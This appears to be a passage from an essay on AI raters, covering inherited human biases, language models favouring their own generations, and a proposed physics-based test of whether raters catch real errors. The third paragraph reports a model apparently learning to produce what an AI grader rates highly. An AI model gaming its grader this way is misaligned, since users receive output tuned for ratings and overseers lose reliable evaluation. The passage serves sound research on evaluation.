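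But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An AI rater trained to match their ratings will presumably learn both preferences. That may be harmless when the agent's ideas are ordinary, but if its best idea is one that no scientist would have had, the AI rater will mark it down, as the scientists would.

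AI raters also have biases that don't come from copying a particular group of raters. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models tend to rate their own text above text that people consider equally good. If one model both writes and rates, it can act on a misconception and then approve the result because of the same misconception. Current models still fall short often enough for this to matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

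An agent may also learn what such raters like. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion of a finished model, so it can't show how training produced the behaviour.

Developers can make AI raters less likely to repeat human raters' errors by training them on measured outcomes instead of human preferences, as long as outcomes are available. Outcomes are mostly unavailable for a pension plan or a new line of research, so the AI rater has to extrapolate from cases that people could check.

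To find out whether an AI rater catches faults that people miss, researchers need questions on which people are known to have been wrong. Measuring its agreement with people would be misleading, because a rater that caught those faults would look unreliable. Physics calculations in which somebody later found a mistake would make a good test, as long as the corrections weren't in the AI rater's training data. Researchers could ask the AI rater, and physicists who hadn't seen the correction, to compare the faulty solution with the corrected one without being told which is which. They should include corrected solutions written by several models. If the AI rater does well only when its own model wrote the correct solution, it may be recognising a familiar style rather than an error in the physics.
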